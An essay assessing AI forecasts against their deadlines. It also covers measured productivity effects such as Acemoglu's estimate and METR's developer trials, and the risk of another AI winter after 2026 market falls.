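People often call AI overhyped without saying which claim has failed. A fair criticism would identify a prediction that others could check and that did not come true by its stated date. Simon and Newell's chess prediction is an example. "AI will transform medicine" can't be tested this way because nobody can say when it would be false.

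An undated promise may still do harm, since it can attract money indefinitely. Martin Lam's *A Rejoinder*, part of an exchange about Lighthill's influence, raises this problem. It gives two examples of untestable propositions. One is that AI will bear rich fruit if we only wait long enough. The other is whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill, so the difficulty affects both sides.

Some dated claims are also hard to check. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. There is no agreed test for the level of an intern, so people could disagree about whether OpenAI had met the first goal. Forecasts that give probabilities are hard to check individually. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance hasn't failed if it doesn't happen,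 and it takes many such forecasts to judge the forecaster.

### Forecasts since deep learning

By this standard the deep learning era has produced plenty of overpromises. It has also produced forecasts that were much too low.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York (Elon Musk) | 2016 | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Ford will mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for ride services | 2016 | 2021 | Missed |
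| More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road (Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | Missed |
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists (Geoffrey Hinton) | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Very good at some scans, but radiologists still do the job |
| AI will write 90 per cent of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed for software in general, though AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories |
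| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, will be about 13 per cent (professional forecasters) | 2021 | June 2022 | 50 per cent |
| An AI has a 2 per cent chance (skilled forecasters) or 9 per cent chance (specialists) of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2025 | Achieved in July 2025 |

Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who had commissioned the forecasts for the MATH benchmark, reported the result in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The best score had been about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected it to roughly double in a year, but it rose about sevenfold, to about 50 per cent, a score they had not expected until 2025. Experts have continued to expect too little. Cotra of METR admitted in the title of a 2026 essay to having underestimated AI capabilities again.

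The forecasters who expected too much had more to gain from their predictions than those who expected too little. Tesla was selling cars with a promise of future self-driving, and Ford wanted investors to see it as a technology company, whereas the people who forecast mathematics scores had nothing to sell. The two groups were also forecasting progress on different problems. A car has to cope with roadworks and pedestrians, and its errors can kill people, while a program can practise mathematics at great speed and check the answers. That would explain why even people without a financial interest in robots have often been too optimistic about them. These reasons overlap, and there are too few examples here to separate their effects.

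It is therefore a mistake to discount all AI predictions equally. A rule drawn from Simon and Newell's forecasts, that every advance will take four times as long as predicted, would have worked well for predictions made about self-driving cars in 2016 but very badly for those made about mathematics in 2021.

The latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, makes a similar observation. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises it as saying that few people predicted even five years ago where AI would be today. It lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming but that people had believed were beyond its reach. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it,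 and ten days after publication Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The deadlines for some of the boldest predictions are only now arriving. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. This resembles the predictions in the letters to Lighthill, but with a much shorter deadline. Proving the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond that standard in mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI can meet the standard in most disciplines.

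### Claimed and measured benefits

In 1972 machines could not do what people had promised. Today's models can do a great deal, but how much they have helped the economy is less clear. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, disagreed. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, quotes his view that very large gains for the whole economy are difficult to arrive at, and contrasts it with the view of Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson that AI could bring "massive productivity gains".

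Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is a simple product. He reckoned that AI could profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6 per cent of the economy within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14.4 per cent on average:

*0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066*

That is a gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. The estimate depends mostly on how many tasks AI can do and how cheaply. If models could profitably take over five times as many tasks and save twice as much on each, the gain would be ten times as large, close to the 7 per cent that Goldman Sachs suggested. Acemoglu based his numbers on studies of early models, so they are probably too low for the models of 2026. His estimate also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which may eventually matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

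So far, national statistics are closer to Acemoglu's view. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI100 panel found no sign of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, is made up mostly of insiders, so critics cannot dismiss its finding as an outsider's, as they did Lighthill's. Quartz reports an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI had contributed 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth.

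Surveys of companies are only a little more encouraging. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of large organisations were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (The Nightly) describes a study in which nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo said that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology industry (*AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, Slashdot, 2026). McKinsey's 37 per cent figure doesn't necessarily contradict this, because small gains at about a third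 of firms could easily be too small to notice in the total.

Neither managers' nor workers' impressions are very reliable, however. In a trial in early 2025, METR took 246 programming tasks from 16 experienced developers and chose at random which ones they could do with AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

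The tools have improved since that trial, which people often quote as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which developers from the first one took about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. METR thought the real benefit was probably bigger but hard to measure, because many developers would not take part if they had to do some of the work without AI, or held back the tasks on which it would have helped them most.

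Faster programming does not produce a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A gap of this size is what one would expect if AI speeds up only part of the job. Suppose writing code takes a third of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it with users, takes as long as before. The whole release then takes

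*2/3 + (1/3) / 2.8 ≈ 0.79*

of the original time, so a team can produce about 27 per cent more releases. Even if the code took no time at all, the increase would be only 50 per cent. To get much more, the team would have to speed up the other two-thirds, which AI agents may eventually do.

There are two good reasons not to conclude that the benefits are small. First, companies take time to reorganise. The Nightly notes that productivity growth was disappointing for years after personal computers became widespread, and that much of the American revival in the 1990s came from shops that had used computers to change how they managed deliveries and stock. Second, official statistics mostly miss the value of free services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. That is equivalent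 to about half a per cent of American output, and is up from $112 billion twelve months earlier.

Supporters of AI could also use the comparison with personal computers as an excuse to keep asking for more time. Setting a date would make the comparison more useful. Personal computers spread through offices in the early 1980s, and productivity growth picked up around 1995. If AI follows the same course from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the gains should be plain in national statistics by the mid-2030s. The ten-year period in Goldman Sachs's forecast ends at about the same time, so the forecast has not failed yet.

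### Is another winter likely?

The term "AI winter" came from people who feared the consequences of overpromising. At a 1984 conference session on "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale asked researchers to imagine that a big government programme had failed, the start-ups had collapsed and everyone was hurriedly renaming their projects. Much of this happened within a few years. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, after ordinary workstations became cheaper and just as good. Expert systems also turned out to be expensive to maintain.

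Investors had some similar worries in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell 5.5 per cent to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. The AI100 panel warned that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed that of earlier booms. The panel also found, Constantin reports, that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 per cent of the American stock market's gains in 2025, so a fall in AI shares would hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI.

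The spending commitments are very large even for companies that are growing quickly. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune reported that the company had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, or about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. If revenue grew fivefold, the commitments would equal less than three years of it, which is much easier to manage, though the company would also have other costs. Its position therefore depends on fast growth continuing for some time.

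That same growth is the first argument against a winter. Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. More than a billion people use AI, and Stanford HAI says it has reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In 1973 hardly anyone outside a few laboratories used it. AI also continues to improve quickly, whereas by the late 1980s many buyers of expert systems had found them hard to extend. People seem unlikely to give up tools they use every day, even if the companies that built them turn out to have spent too much.

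Private money also makes it much harder for a critic to affect AI funding as Lighthill did. In 1973 British AI depended heavily on one council, which could change the field's prospects by turning down a few applications, and researchers had almost no customers to fall back on. Today investors, customers, some governments and several of the world's richest companies pay for AI research, and no review could persuade them all to stop. AI100's judgement of the financial returns was nearly as blunt as anything in Lighthill's report, but no laboratory needed the panel's approval to keep its budget.

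However, markets can withdraw funding faster than a research council, and for worse reasons. Investors watch each other, so a fall in one company's shares can make it harder for the rest to borrow. According to Smith's summary of the AI100 report, a small number of American and Chinese organisations do most of the leading work. If two or three of them ran short of money at once, much of the world's most advanced AI research would shrink. University researchers could not easily take over, since they have far less computing power.

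Self-driving cars have already been through a small winter of this kind. After the early deadlines passed, investors lost patience, and in October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was supposed to supply their self-driving technology. General Motors later stopped funding its own robotaxis. Waymo, backed by Google's very rich owner, Alphabet, carried on. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars. The companies that withdrew were right that the promised dates were wrong, but the technology worked a few years later.

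On this evidence, a sharp fall in AI investment seems quite possible, but most funders and talented researchers seem unlikely to abandon the field for a decade. The nearest comparison may be the internet after 2000. The Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters in two and a half years and many companies disappeared, yet the number of people online continued to grow. However, the fibre-optic cables left over from that boom stayed useful for decades, while AI chips become outdated in a few years, so an AI slump would leave less for the next generation of companies to buy cheaply.

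Funding could also fall for reasons other than disappointment. Constantin reports that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and some politicians want to stop the development of more powerful systems because they consider them dangerous. If governments did this, researchers might face a shortage of money and computers much like the one in Britain after 1973. But Lighthill thought general-purpose machines were too remote to justify the expense, whereas the people who now want to halt the research fear it will succeed.
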